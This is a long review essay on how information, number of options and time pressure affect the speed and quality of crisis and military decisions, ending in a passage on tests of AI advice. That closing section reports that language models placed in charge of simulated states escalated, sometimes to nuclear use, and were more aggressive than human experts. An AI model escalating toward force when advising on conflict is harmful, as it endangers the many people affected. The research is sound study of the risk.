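Doubling the clarity of the evidence cuts the decision time by more than a third and removes most of the errors. An army that buys software to speed up decisions is counting on this. But the operator may respond to better evidence by demanding more of it. If he also doubles his bound, a, which is the amount of evidence he requires before deciding, he takes longer than he did with the poorer evidence, though he is almost never wrong. A much smaller increase, to an a of about 1.53, is enough to use up the time saved. The decision then takes 0.76, as it did with the poorer evidence, and errors fall to about 0.2 per cent.

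In the conflicting case, some new reports point towards "hostile" and others towards "harmless", so they partly cancel out and v drops. The operator has more information but decides more slowly and is wrong more than twice as often.

The error rate depends only on the product of a and v. An operator with conflicting evidence who wanted to bring his errors back down to 12 per cent would have to double a, and would take 3.05 to decide, four times as long as at the start. An operator whose evidence was twice as clear, and who accepted a 12 per cent error rate, could halve a and decide in 0.19, a quarter of the original time. The same improvement in evidence can thus lead to a decision in 0.19 or in 1.00, depending on whether the person wants speed or accuracy. Somebody sorting routine contacts would probably choose speed, while one hopes that a president considering an attack would choose accuracy.

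Information can also speed up a decision without improving it. Suppose the operator hears every report twice, from two colleagues reading the same screen, and counts both as new evidence. His score then moves twice as far for each report, which has the same effect as halving a. With the original evidence, he decides in 0.23 instead of 0.76 and is wrong 27 per cent of the time instead of 12. Something like this may have happened on the *Vincennes*, where the captain heard one man's mistaken report that an aircraft was descending, then heard it again from the officer advising him. Software that produced several summaries of one intercepted message could have the same effect on a whole staff.

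The model fits choices that take a second or two, with evidence arriving steadily. A cabinet receives evidence irregularly, and ministers can ask for more or do nothing for now. The formulas cannot predict how many hours a government will take to decide. They are useful here because they separate how clear the evidence is from how cautious the decision-maker is, and people who claim that information speeds decisions usually assume something about both.

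### The number of options

Software often gives commanders more options as well as more facts. The British psychologist William Hick (1952) tested how the number of options affects speed by having people press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. Reaction time grew with the number of lamps, but each added lamp increased it by less. Under Hick's law, reaction time is proportional to log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of equally likely options. The logarithm is 1 for one option, 2 for three and 3 for seven, so going from three options to seven adds as much time as going from one to three.

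Hick's law greatly underestimates how long an officer would need to choose among the 300 or so solutions per problem in the Air Force experiments. It predicts that this would take only about four times as long as choosing among three, but Hick's participants could see at once which key was right and had practised pressing it. An officer who needed a minute to read each plan would spend three minutes on three plans and five hours on 300. In practice he would read only the first few, so the time he takes depends mostly on how many options the designers put at the top of the screen.

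### Confidence that outruns accuracy

In a well-known experiment, Stuart Oskamp (1965) asked 32 people to judge a real man, given the name Joseph Kidd, from his life story. Eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were psychology students. They read the story in four instalments, beginning with a few basic facts and ending with Kidd's time in the army and after it. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and said how likely they were to be right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have got 20 per cent right on average.

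| Instalments read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Two | 23 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Three | 28 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Four | 28 per cent | 53 per cent |

By the end, the judges expected to be right about twice as often as they were. They also changed their answers less often as they read more, revising about 13 of the 25 after the second instalment and about eight after the last.

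Paul Slovic found much the same in 1973 with eight experienced handicappers, who estimate racehorses' chances. He showed them 88 kinds of information from the horses' past-performance charts and asked which they would want most. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, using their preferred 5, 10, 20 and 40 items. With five items they picked the winner about 17 per cent of the time, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With 40 items they were no more accurate on average, but they were almost twice as confident. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, later used the result in a book for intelligence analysts, who tend to ask for more data when they might do better to question their assumptions.

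Both experiments suggest how more information could lead people to act sooner, though neither measured how quickly they would act. Suppose a leader will order a strike once he is at least half sure of an enemy's intentions. If he resembled Oskamp's average judge, he would hold back after three instalments and strike after the fourth, though he would understand the enemy hardly any better than after the first. If software delivered all four in an hour instead of a week, he would strike days earlier. But he might equally become half sure that the enemy was bluffing, and wait. Growing confidence makes people more likely to do what they were already inclined to do, so it is most dangerous in a government that leans towards force.

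More information does not always increase confidence. In *How causal information affects decisions* (2020), an experiment on everyday choices, people with experience of a subject made worse decisions and were less confident when they received a simple diagram of causes and effects than when they received nothing. The experiment forced everyone to choose, and the researchers suspected that people might have done nothing if they had been given that option. The result may differ from Oskamp's because a life story is easy to fit to an existing impression, whereas a diagram can remind an experienced person of complications. If so, a commander might become more confident as he read a smooth AI-written narrative, but less confident if he saw the same facts as a chart of competing causes.

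### Putting the choice off

*Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) tested whether people postpone a decision more often when they have competing reasons to choose different options. In one example, retold in UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011), people imagined passing a shop that was selling a popular Sony CD player at a very low price. Sixty-six per cent said they would buy it and 34 per cent said they would wait. When other participants were also offered a better, more expensive Aiwa player at a good price, 27 per cent chose the Sony, 27 per cent chose the Aiwa, and 46 per cent said they would wait.

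This contradicts the classical theory of choice, under which someone who prefers the Sony to waiting still prefers it when an Aiwa is also on offer. Tversky and Shafir argued that the second player creates a conflict between price and quality that the buyer cannot easily settle. In a third version the second player was plainly inferior to the Sony, and only 24 per cent waited, fewer than when the Sony was the only player on offer. An extra option therefore delayed the choice when it was a real rival and sped it up when it made another option look good. A staff that wanted an air strike approved could exploit this by listing a plainly worse air strike beside it.

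Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, explained such results by proposing that people facing a conflict look for an argument that will justify one option to themselves and to others. A cheap Sony alone gives people a good reason to buy it, and adding a bad Aiwa still leaves them with a good reason to buy the Sony, but adding a good Aiwa gives them a reason to buy each. This resembles the drift-diffusion model with conflicting evidence, and *The dynamics of deferred decision* (2016) formalizes the connection by adding a time limit. If the score doesn't reach either bound in time, the person defers. Conflict slows the score's movement toward a bound, so it makes deferral more likely.

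*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) notes that people are more likely to defer a decision when the options are similarly attractive. In its experiments, people put off important decisions more than trivial ones, even when waiting gained them nothing, unless one option was clearly best. A decision about war is as important as any, so these results suggest that leaders will hesitate by default, and that software would weaken this hesitation if it made one option look clearly best.

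People will even wait for information that should not affect their choice. In another experiment by Tversky and Shafir, students imagined that they had just taken a hard examination and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those who imagined they had passed, 54 per cent would buy the holiday, as would 57 per cent of those who imagined they had failed. When the result was still unknown, only 32 per cent would buy, and 61 per cent would pay five dollars to keep the offer open until they heard. Most people would have bought the holiday whatever the result, perhaps as a reward for passing or a consolation for failing, but they wanted to know the result first.

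Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir (1998) showed that such waiting can change the decision. Their participants played a loan officer considering a mortgage for a graduate with a good job who had failed to pay a debt. Of those told at the start that the debt was $5,000, 71 per cent rejected him. Other participants first read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could wait to find out. Most waited, and learned that it was $5,000. They now had the same facts as the first group, but only about 21 per cent of this group rejected him. Having waited for the figure, people apparently gave it more weight, and $5,000 was small compared with $25,000. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, cite the work as evidence that people seek out information that can harm their decisions.

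In a crisis, a government might put off a strike until the next satellite pass shows whether one ship has left port, although it would have made the same choice either way. The delay itself could help by giving diplomats a few more hours. But ministers who had waited all night for news of the ship might then treat its departure as decisive. Faster collection would shorten the wait, but it would not stop them from giving the news too much weight.

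These were questionnaires about shopping, holidays and loans, and participants lost nothing by waiting. A commander who expects an attack stands to lose a great deal by waiting, so Tversky and Shafir's findings about shoppers don't show how he would behave.

### Hunting targets on a map

An experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory, published in 2016, came closer to military work and did measure time. Twenty-four of the laboratory's civilian employees directed four platoons around an on-screen grid to capture hidden targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and the players received one, five or nine written reports of where it was. Half of the reports were right and the rest were one square out, so a target reported at both C7 and C9 had to be at C8.

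All the reports were relevant, so a player who combined them well should have found targets faster with nine than with one. The average capture took 19.05 seconds with one report, 21.10 with five and 21.14 with nine, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. With only 24 players, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The researchers also ran a program that combined the same reports perfectly. It was much faster with five or nine reports than with one, so the extra reports contained useful information that could have made the players faster but did not.

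That comparison gives some support to both sides of the dispute about AI. Sending officers more reports, even good ones, did not make them quicker. A machine that combined the reports into a single location could have done so, because the players would then have had one clear piece of evidence. But while a program can perfectly solve a problem like catching a stationary target, it cannot calculate an enemy government's intentions from sightings.

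A second experiment put 56 students in pairs, with one reading the reports and the other moving the platoons. In some pairs both partners could see everything, while in others each saw only what their own job required. Seeing everything did not significantly change the pairs' speed, but it lowered their ratings of how well they understood the situation, from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and of how much they trusted their partner, from 3.76 to 3.42. The researchers thought that partners had begun to second-guess each other. Since the students rated themselves, they may only have become more modest about what they knew.

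The pairs also used two sources, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A capture took 11.20 seconds on average when labels correctly showed which was which and 13.24 seconds with no labels, a difference that could have been chance. With the labels swapped, it took 16.97 seconds, which was significantly slower. Swapped labels therefore added more time than correct ones saved. Decision-support systems often attach a confidence level to each finding, and a wrong level might waste more time than giving none.

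Information overload occurs when further information makes decisions slower or worse. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) found a similar effect when they asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against frost. People with access to every kind of forecast made worse decisions than those who received only one or two kinds. Chewning and Harrell (1990) asked people to judge which firms were heading for financial trouble, using four, six or eight indicators. About a third showed signs of overload, ignoring some indicators and judging less consistently. The point of overload therefore varies a good deal between people.

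Too little information can also delay decisions. American navy researchers who watched fleet exercises noticed that officers often put off decisions when their tactical information became unreliable, and overlooked other sources that could have helped. A ship's crew that loses its radar picture will probably decide faster once the picture returns. When a crew knows almost nothing, the first few good reports are likely to help a great deal, and the ninth report on the same target much less.

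### Two facts too many

Kleinberg, a computer scientist at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, and Marsh, a psychologist at Lehigh University, tested how little extra information it takes to make a decision worse. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday problems, such as how a woman could best raise money online for her cat's dental surgery. Some saw a simple diagram showing only the causes and effects relevant to the question. Others saw a complex diagram of 12 factors with up to 16 links, which included everything in the simple one. Still others saw no diagram.

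The fourth experiment, with 400 people, added a version of the simple diagram with two more factors. These factors were true and, if anything, meant to help people rule out a wrong answer. A fifth experiment, with 800 people, let participants choose how much information they wanted before each question.

| Diagram | Correct when researchers assigned it | Correct when participants picked it |
|---|---|---|
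| None | 54 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Simple | 75 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Simple plus two factors | 63 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Complex | 59 per cent | 70 per cent |

When the researchers assigned the diagrams, two extra factors lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, and people who saw them were not significantly more accurate than those with the complex diagram or none. When people chose their own diagram, the extra factors did little harm, and the gap between 80 and 77 per cent could have been chance. The second column therefore shows that extra factors do not always lower accuracy, but people who choose their own diagram may differ in ability or interest, so the first column is the better guide to the information's effect.

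The university's press release, published in Lab Manager as *Want to Make Better Decisions?*, somewhat overstates these results. It reports that people who asked for more information made poorer decisions than those who asked for less. That is true of people who chose the complex diagram over the simple one, but those who asked for no information did at least as badly and were also the most confident.

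In another experiment, Kleinberg and Marsh kept the complex diagram on the screen and coloured the relevant path orange. Accuracy was 81 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the colour. People could evidently cope with 12 factors once they knew which ones to look at, so the amount of information does not seem to have been the main problem. This is the best evidence here that well-presented information helps, and it favours software that picks out the relevant information over software that only collects it.

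However, the researchers knew the right answer to each question and so knew which path to colour, while software in a crisis would have to guess. One of their questions shows what highlighting can do when no answer is clearly right. It concerned an overweight man who could either add vegetables to his recipes, which would affect his diet directly, or skip food advertisements, which would affect it indirectly. With no diagram, 96 per cent chose the vegetables and 1 per cent the advertisements. With a simple diagram of the chain from advertisements to diet to weight, 55 per cent chose the vegetables and 44 per cent the advertisements. Colouring the same chain in the complex diagram had a similar but weaker effect. A display that highlighted the chain from an enemy's radar to its missiles to a threatened city might likewise move a commander towards hitting the radar, whether or not that was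 wise.

None of these experiments recorded how long people took. People given a simple diagram may well have answered faster, since they had less to read, but the published results establish only that their answers were better.

### When more choice does no harm

The belief that too many options paralyse people owes much to a study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000). Shoppers in an upmarket grocery came to a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams. Thirty per cent of those who saw six later bought a jam, compared with 3 per cent of those who saw 24. Benjamin Scheibehenne found no such effect when he repeated the experiment in a German supermarket.

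Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. Most compared about six options with 24 or 30, and measured satisfaction or whether people chose at all. The average effect was effectively zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). The results varied widely, as some experiments found strong overload and others found that more choice was better. Published studies were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had preferred the surprising result.

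An average near zero can hide real effects in opposite directions. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertainty about what one wants, and a wish to minimise effort. After accounting for these conditions, it found a significant overall effect. The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because Scheibehenne and colleagues had also found that people with expertise or clear preferences benefit from more options. In shops, more variety may even help overall. *The effect of retail assortment size on perceptions, choice, and sales* (Sethuraman, Gázquez-Abad and Martínez-López, 2022) pooled 177 studies and estimated that 10 per cent more products bring a net benefit of a little under 1 per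 cent.

Having only one option can put people off. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025), people who could choose among four or 16 mental-health exercises appeared more likely to practise one than people who were given a single exercise, and were more satisfied with their decision. This seems to conflict with the CD player experiment, in which more people bought when they saw one good offer than when they saw two. However, choosing between the CD players meant trading off price against quality, while the exercises were free and people gave up little by trying one.

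Leaders in a crisis meet some of the conditions for choice overload. Their options are complex, the task is hard, and they often don't know what they want most. They must also justify their decisions afterwards to parliaments, allies and historians. *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, reports three studies with 598 participants, in which overload was mostly absent. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, the need to justify one's choice was the only factor tested that increased it. A minister who has to defend a decision in public may therefore be unable to choose from a long list of options that would not trouble a shopper.

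On the other hand, leaders have experts around them, and some have firm preferences. A general who already favours bombing will not be overloaded when software offers him 30 plans. He will look for the bombing plans, and a longer list makes him more likely to find one he likes. More options could therefore lead him to use force sooner, while slowing down a colleague with no settled view. An experiment that averaged the two could show no effect because the changes would offset each other.

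The effects of more information may depend on time pressure. The 2010 analysis included a small unpublished experiment in which people chose chocolates from either a large or a small selection. Under time pressure, people with the large selection were much less satisfied than those with the small one, but without it they were hardly less satisfied.

### Information that a machine wrote

Most of these experiments used typed reports, price tags or diagrams that people had drawn. AI-written information could affect speed differently because it takes little effort to produce, so there may be much more of it, and because it is fluent even when it is wrong. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews what psychologists know about false or misleading information, including the convincing errors of language models.

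People tend to believe what they read, and a statement seems truer each time they meet it. An AI system that repeated one doubtful report in a summary, a map label and a list of recommendations could therefore make that report look well established. Someone misled in this way would be like the radar operator who counts every report twice, and so decides faster and worse. More deliberation makes people better at spotting false headlines, and warnings that information may be untrue also help, but both probably take time. The experts in the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan workshop also questioned their imaginary AI assistant before they would trust it, and some officers in current wars describe hesitating when they have too much data.

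Much of the research that Allred and colleagues review tests whether people can tell true statements from false ones. They want more research on what people then do, because people do not always act on their judgements. In one study they cite, people shared 16 per cent of the headlines they had identified as false. An official could likewise doubt a machine's warning and still pass it up the chain without mentioning his doubts.

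Researchers could directly test how AI information affects decision time by giving military staffs the same raw reports, adding an AI summary for half of the staffs, and setting no deadline. They would record when each staff finished reading, when it decided, and whether it chose to act or wait. Recording the choice would let them distinguish a fast decision to hold fire from a fast decision to shoot.

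The test would also need to run for more than an afternoon, because the early effects of a new tool can differ from its later ones. In an American military experiment on shared displays, teams became slower when they first received one, probably because it demanded their attention. In later trials the display helped, and teams performed much better even after the researchers took it away, because each member had learned what the others were doing.

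## Experiments on time pressure and choice

In most of the experiments on information, people decided in their own time. Other researchers have set deadlines and observed what people gave up to meet them. Herek and colleagues found that careless decisions tended to end worse in the 19 presidential crises they studied, but they could not tell whether haste makes people careless. The deadline experiments help answer that question.

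### Deciding on less evidence

A person in a hurry decides on less evidence. In the drift-diffusion model he lowers his bound, which makes his decisions faster but less accurate. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. How much his errors increase depends on how hurried he already was. With a bound of 2, the radar operator takes 1.93 units of time on average and is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Lowering the bound to 1.5 saves a little over half a unit and raises his errors to 5 per cent. If his bound is already 1, saving another half unit raises his errors from 12 per cent to 27 per cent. By the same logic, a cabinet with a week to decide probably loses little accuracy if its deadline moves up by an hour, but leaders with ten minutes could lose a great deal if they have three minutes fewer.

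People also rely more on their expectations when they are rushed. Suppose intelligence reports have led the operator to expect an attack, so his score starts at 0.25 instead of zero. That is a quarter of the way to a bound of 1, but halfway to a bound of 0.5. The table shows the share of harmless aircraft he would call hostile.

| What the operator expects | Bound of 1 | Bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
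| No attack (score starts at −0.25) | 6 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Nothing in particular | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| An attack (score starts at 0.25) | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |

In the model, an operator who expects an attack and has to hurry mistakes more than half of the harmless aircraft he sees for attackers. One who expects peace and has to hurry would let 54 per cent of real attackers through. The model therefore suggests that haste is most likely to lead to force when people already fear an attack, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did and as most governments would in a nuclear crisis. It gives no reason to think that haste favours force in general.

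### What hurried people leave out

*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews laboratory studies of how people decide when time is short. Some people work faster, and others filter, attending to what seems important and ignoring the rest. People also fall back on habit, and a few miss the deadline. In some experiments, people who filtered concentrated on the bad points of each option, and in others on the good points, apparently depending on which mattered more to the choice. Time pressure can also make people less creative and less able to see a new use for a familiar thing. This fits Holsti's finding that the leaders of 1914 saw fewer ways out as time ran short, and Kennedy's belief that his advisers would have chosen less prudently if they had had only a day.

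Ignoring information can be sensible, however. Suppose ministers must judge four possible responses on five considerations, and each of the 20 facts takes a minute to establish. If they have only eight minutes, a minister who studies one response at a time will learn all five facts about the first, three about the second and none about the other two. A minister who takes one consideration at a time, starting with the most important, can compare all four responses on the two that matter most.

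In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten decision rules on a computer. The most thorough rule multiplied every value by its importance and added up the results. Simpler rules used only the most important attribute, or eliminated options that fell below a cutoff on one attribute after another. Under time limits, several simple rules picked better options than the thorough one, probably because they had got further when time ran out. No simple rule did well in every setting. In two experiments, Payne and colleagues then found that people adapted to time pressure in much the same ways that had worked well in the simulation.

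The simple rules work only if people know which consideration matters most, and in a crisis they often disagree about that. A minister who puts "prevent an attack" first will choose a different response from one who puts "avoid starting a war" first, and both may decide before considering how the enemy will interpret the move.

Aiming for accuracy can lead to worse results when delay is harmful. *When time is money* reports experiments that had no fixed deadline, but in which people's reward shrank as they waited. People told to concentrate on accuracy had a lower expected payoff than people told to save effort. This finding applies less to a government whose forces can survive a first strike, because delay does it less harm.

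Maule and Summers also list some benefits of deadlines. Hurried people are less swayed by trivial changes in a problem's wording, and less inclined to pick an option merely because it lies between two others. Staff who wanted a limited air strike might list it between doing nothing and a full invasion, and this might influence a minister less if the minister were in a hurry. Deadlines can also stop people putting off a choice when there are many options.

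### Gambles in four seconds

The worry about haste is that it might make people bolder as well as more prone to error. *Tempus fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) reports two experiments in which time pressure had no effect on the risks people took with possible gains but made them more cautious about losses.

An earlier version, *Tempus Fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2011), describes an experiment with 176 students in Amsterdam. They chose between pairs of gambles for real money and earned €17.15 on average. Some had up to a minute for each choice and typically took about six seconds. Others had four seconds and typically took just over two. One choice was between losing €10 for certain and an even chance of losing €20 or nothing. In other choices, both options lost money on average, but only one offered a chance of a gain. For example, students could accept a loss of either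 €11 or €14, or take a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of losing €17 and a 15 per cent chance of winning €8. The gamble was worse by €1.80 on average.

| Choice | Up to a minute | Four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Took a sure gain over an equally valuable gamble | 73.9 per cent | 71.7 per cent |
| Took a sure loss over an equally costly gamble | 46.7 per cent | 60.1 per cent |
| Took the long shot at a gain | 28 per cent | 47 per cent |
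| Took the long shot, with average values on the screen | 10 per cent | 41 per cent |

Students under time pressure were more willing to accept a sure loss, but also more willing to take a long shot that might leave them ahead. Kocher and colleagues think that people in a hurry focus mainly on their chance of breaking even. They would then find no gamble especially attractive when both options lose, but would be drawn to a 15 per cent chance of winning when the alternative offers none. The preference for long shots is the more worrying result for a crisis, because a leader who is losing a war and has one desperate plan that might still win it faces a similar choice.

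The last row is relevant to decision support. Showing people the average value of each gamble made them less likely to take the long shot, both with and without time pressure. But with four seconds to choose, 41 per cent still took it, even though the screen showed that it was the worse bet.

It is hard to say which of a leader's options corresponds to the gamble in an experiment. Bombing a missile site is a gamble if the enemy may retaliate. But an officer who thinks an aircraft is about to attack his ship may see shooting it down as the safe choice and waiting as the gamble. More caution about losses could therefore make the leader less likely to bomb the site but the officer more likely to fire.

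### Are quick decisions kinder?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed in 2012 that people are more cooperative when they decide quickly. They argued that cooperation is a habit, which most people learn because it usually benefits them in daily life, and that selfishness takes thought. In their game, four strangers decide how much money to put into a common pool. The experimenters double the pool and share it equally, so a player who puts in a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, although the group gains. People who had to decide quickly contributed more than people who had to wait first.

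Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 new preregistered runs of the experiment and did not reproduce the original effect. Counting all participants, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the group that waited, whereas in the original data it had contributed 8.6 points more. If the original effect had held generally, it would have been an argument that fast decisions favour peace.

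The original analysis had counted only people who obeyed the time limits. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, they too found a large difference, of 10.37 points. But 65.9 per cent of their hurried participants had missed the deadline, while 7.5 per cent of those told to wait had answered too soon. The people who met the deadline may have been unusual, which could distort the comparison. In an invented example, each group has 50 people who always give everything and 50 who always give nothing, so the deadline changes nobody's choice. If 25 of the givers and ten of the others answer in time, 71 per cent of the hurried people counted are givers. In the group told to wait, where nearly everybody complies, the figure is about 50 per cent. The deadline therefore appears to raise generosity by 21 points.

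Only a third of people met the deadline, which may make it a weak test. Even if the whole effect fell on that third, the overall difference of −0.37 points would mean a change of only about one point among them, in the selfish direction. The experiments with gambles mostly avoid this problem, since any comparison of single choices lost at most eight of the 176 students for being too slow.

Time pressure reliably makes people less accurate, at least in tasks they have not practised. It does not reliably make them more or less likely to use force. Neither the gambles nor the game involved an enemy, so they do not come close to testing whether a hurried leader would attack. But the results are evidence against any simple rule that time pressure makes people reckless or kind.

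### What experienced officers recognise

Practice can change how much haste harms a decision. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers decided in under a minute at about 78 per cent of these points, and showed signs of comparing two options at fewer than 12 per cent. At over 80 per cent, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. Most of the time they did not feel that they were making decisions.

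Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The officer thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan, and he considers a different action only if he cannot fix the first. Because he never intended to list and compare options, a short deadline disrupts his decision-making little.

One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water did less than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

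Klein and colleagues relied on officers' memories of their decisions and did not study whether the decisions were correct. They also found that officers relied less on recognition when a fire was very unfamiliar. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain, and nobody who fought it at first had seen anything like it. Officers made more than half of the 22 decisions there without relying on recognition, usually in consultation with others. Nine decisions at this fire took longer than five minutes, while none of the 134 at the other incidents did.

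### When to trust a quick judgement

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, worked with Klein for several years to examine their disagreements, and they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they concluded that a quick judgement deserves trust when the situation is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet them, and in a large study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

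Oskamp's judges showed that confidence is no substitute for regular cues and practice. Skill in one task also doesn't always extend to another. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. On that evidence, a president could reasonably accept a specialist's quick judgment that a photograph shows a missile launcher, but should be slower to accept an analyst's quick judgment about what the enemy intends to do with it.

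Nuclear crises give leaders too little practice and feedback to improve their judgement. A leader may face only one in a career, and the Americans didn't learn about the Soviet tactical weapons in Cuba until 30 years after the crisis. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A government that strikes because it senses an attack coming might likewise cause a war that seems to prove it right.

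Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms often judge better than people when cues are weak, because algorithms use the cues consistently. But an algorithm needs many similar past cases, such as a bank's loan records, and no comparable set of cases exists for nuclear crises.

Quick judgement looks more reliable in air defence. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker, where the best moves improve the odds without guaranteeing success. An air-defence crew can practise hundreds of interceptions in a simulator and learn within minutes whether each decision was right. The crew's quick judgement about the path of an incoming missile therefore deserves more trust than a president's quick judgement about a rival's intentions.

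What a crew learns depends on its drills. If most of the unknown aircraft in its exercises turn out to be attacking, it will learn to expect an attack, and near a civilian airport that expectation is nearly always wrong. The crew may be expert at stopping a missile but inexperienced at recognising an airliner that is running late. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. The disaster also helped bring together researchers who study experts at work.

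### Groups that share a bias

Heads of government rarely decide alone, so it matters whether advisers correct a leader's hasty errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used three large experiments to test how deciding in groups affects several biases that scholars have linked to hawkish choices. These include discounting a proposal because an adversary made it, assuming that an adversary did harm on purpose, and gambling to avoid a certain loss. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), one of the researchers, Carly Wayne, said groups might be just as likely as individuals to take foreign policy "in more hawkish directions". Joshua Kertzer, discussing the war in Ukraine, thought Vladimir Putin might take greater risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that discussion with advisers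 was unlikely to prevent this.

If every minister thinks the enemy acted deliberately, hearing the others agree may make each more certain. An extra hour of such discussion, which AI might make possible, would do little to encourage restraint. This weakens the argument that saved time helps more than it supports the fear that haste is dangerous, because the experiments compared groups with individuals, not hurried groups with patient ones. Moreover, the bias towards gambling on losses weakened when the Amsterdam students had to hurry, at least when neither option offered a gain.

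Which advisers a president consults may matter as much as how long they talk. In a 2022 talk at the University of Michigan, Kertzer introduced a collection of 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and argued that advisers' own leanings on the use of force shape what the state does. A president with ten minutes to decide will probably hear from fewer people than one with a week. If most of those people are officers on a military conference line, the deadline will have changed the advice without changing how anyone thinks.

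Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise that might help such a group and is short enough for a cabinet with only half an hour to decide. The leader describes the plan, everyone imagines that it has failed disastrously, and each person spends two minutes writing down why. Everyone then reads out their reasons, beginning with the leader. People find more faults when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise gives doubters permission to speak.

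### From students to heads of government

Maule and Summers point out that laboratory studies of time pressure consist largely of students making imaginary choices between apartments or gambles, and that nobody had tested whether the results hold for experienced managers. They surveyed 220 people, most of them managers, about a recent decision they had made under time pressure. Some thought the pressure had made the decision worse and others thought it had helped, but these are opinions of their own decisions.

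Time pressure probably limits the information leaders can use, as it did for students, because a president cannot examine 20 facts in eight minutes either. A good staff can reduce this loss by selecting the most important facts. It is much less certain that the findings about risk apply to leaders. A student with four seconds to decide whether to risk €20 is not responsible for anyone else, while a president may be thinking of millions of deaths, his allies and his place in history. Leaders have also often reached office by taking risks that others would not. The fire officers are a better comparison in that lives depended on their decisions, but they did not face an adversary who could deceive them or misread their intentions.

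Participants in laboratory experiments also have less control over deadlines than government leaders do. A participant who ignores a deadline loses money or is excluded from the analysis. A leader can sometimes question whether the deadline is real, as Kennedy did when he put off retaliating for the shooting down of a U-2 over Cuba. Experiments with fixed time limits cannot measure how well people judge whether a deadline is real.

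## Tests of AI advice in simulated crises

For AI advice to result in a leader using force, the software has to recommend force and the leader has to follow the recommendation. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately. Some have put language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded what the models chose. Others have given people advice that was sometimes wrong and recorded who followed it.

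### Language models in charge

The early tests used models that are now long out of date. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run invented countries. All five escalated to some degree, often through arms races and in ways that were hard to predict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the scenario's details.

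In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three later models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the models led two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced these three too.

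On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own intended move, and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option for severity but hid the scores from the models, so they had to judge each option's severity from its description.

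| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert (125) | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 93 per cent |
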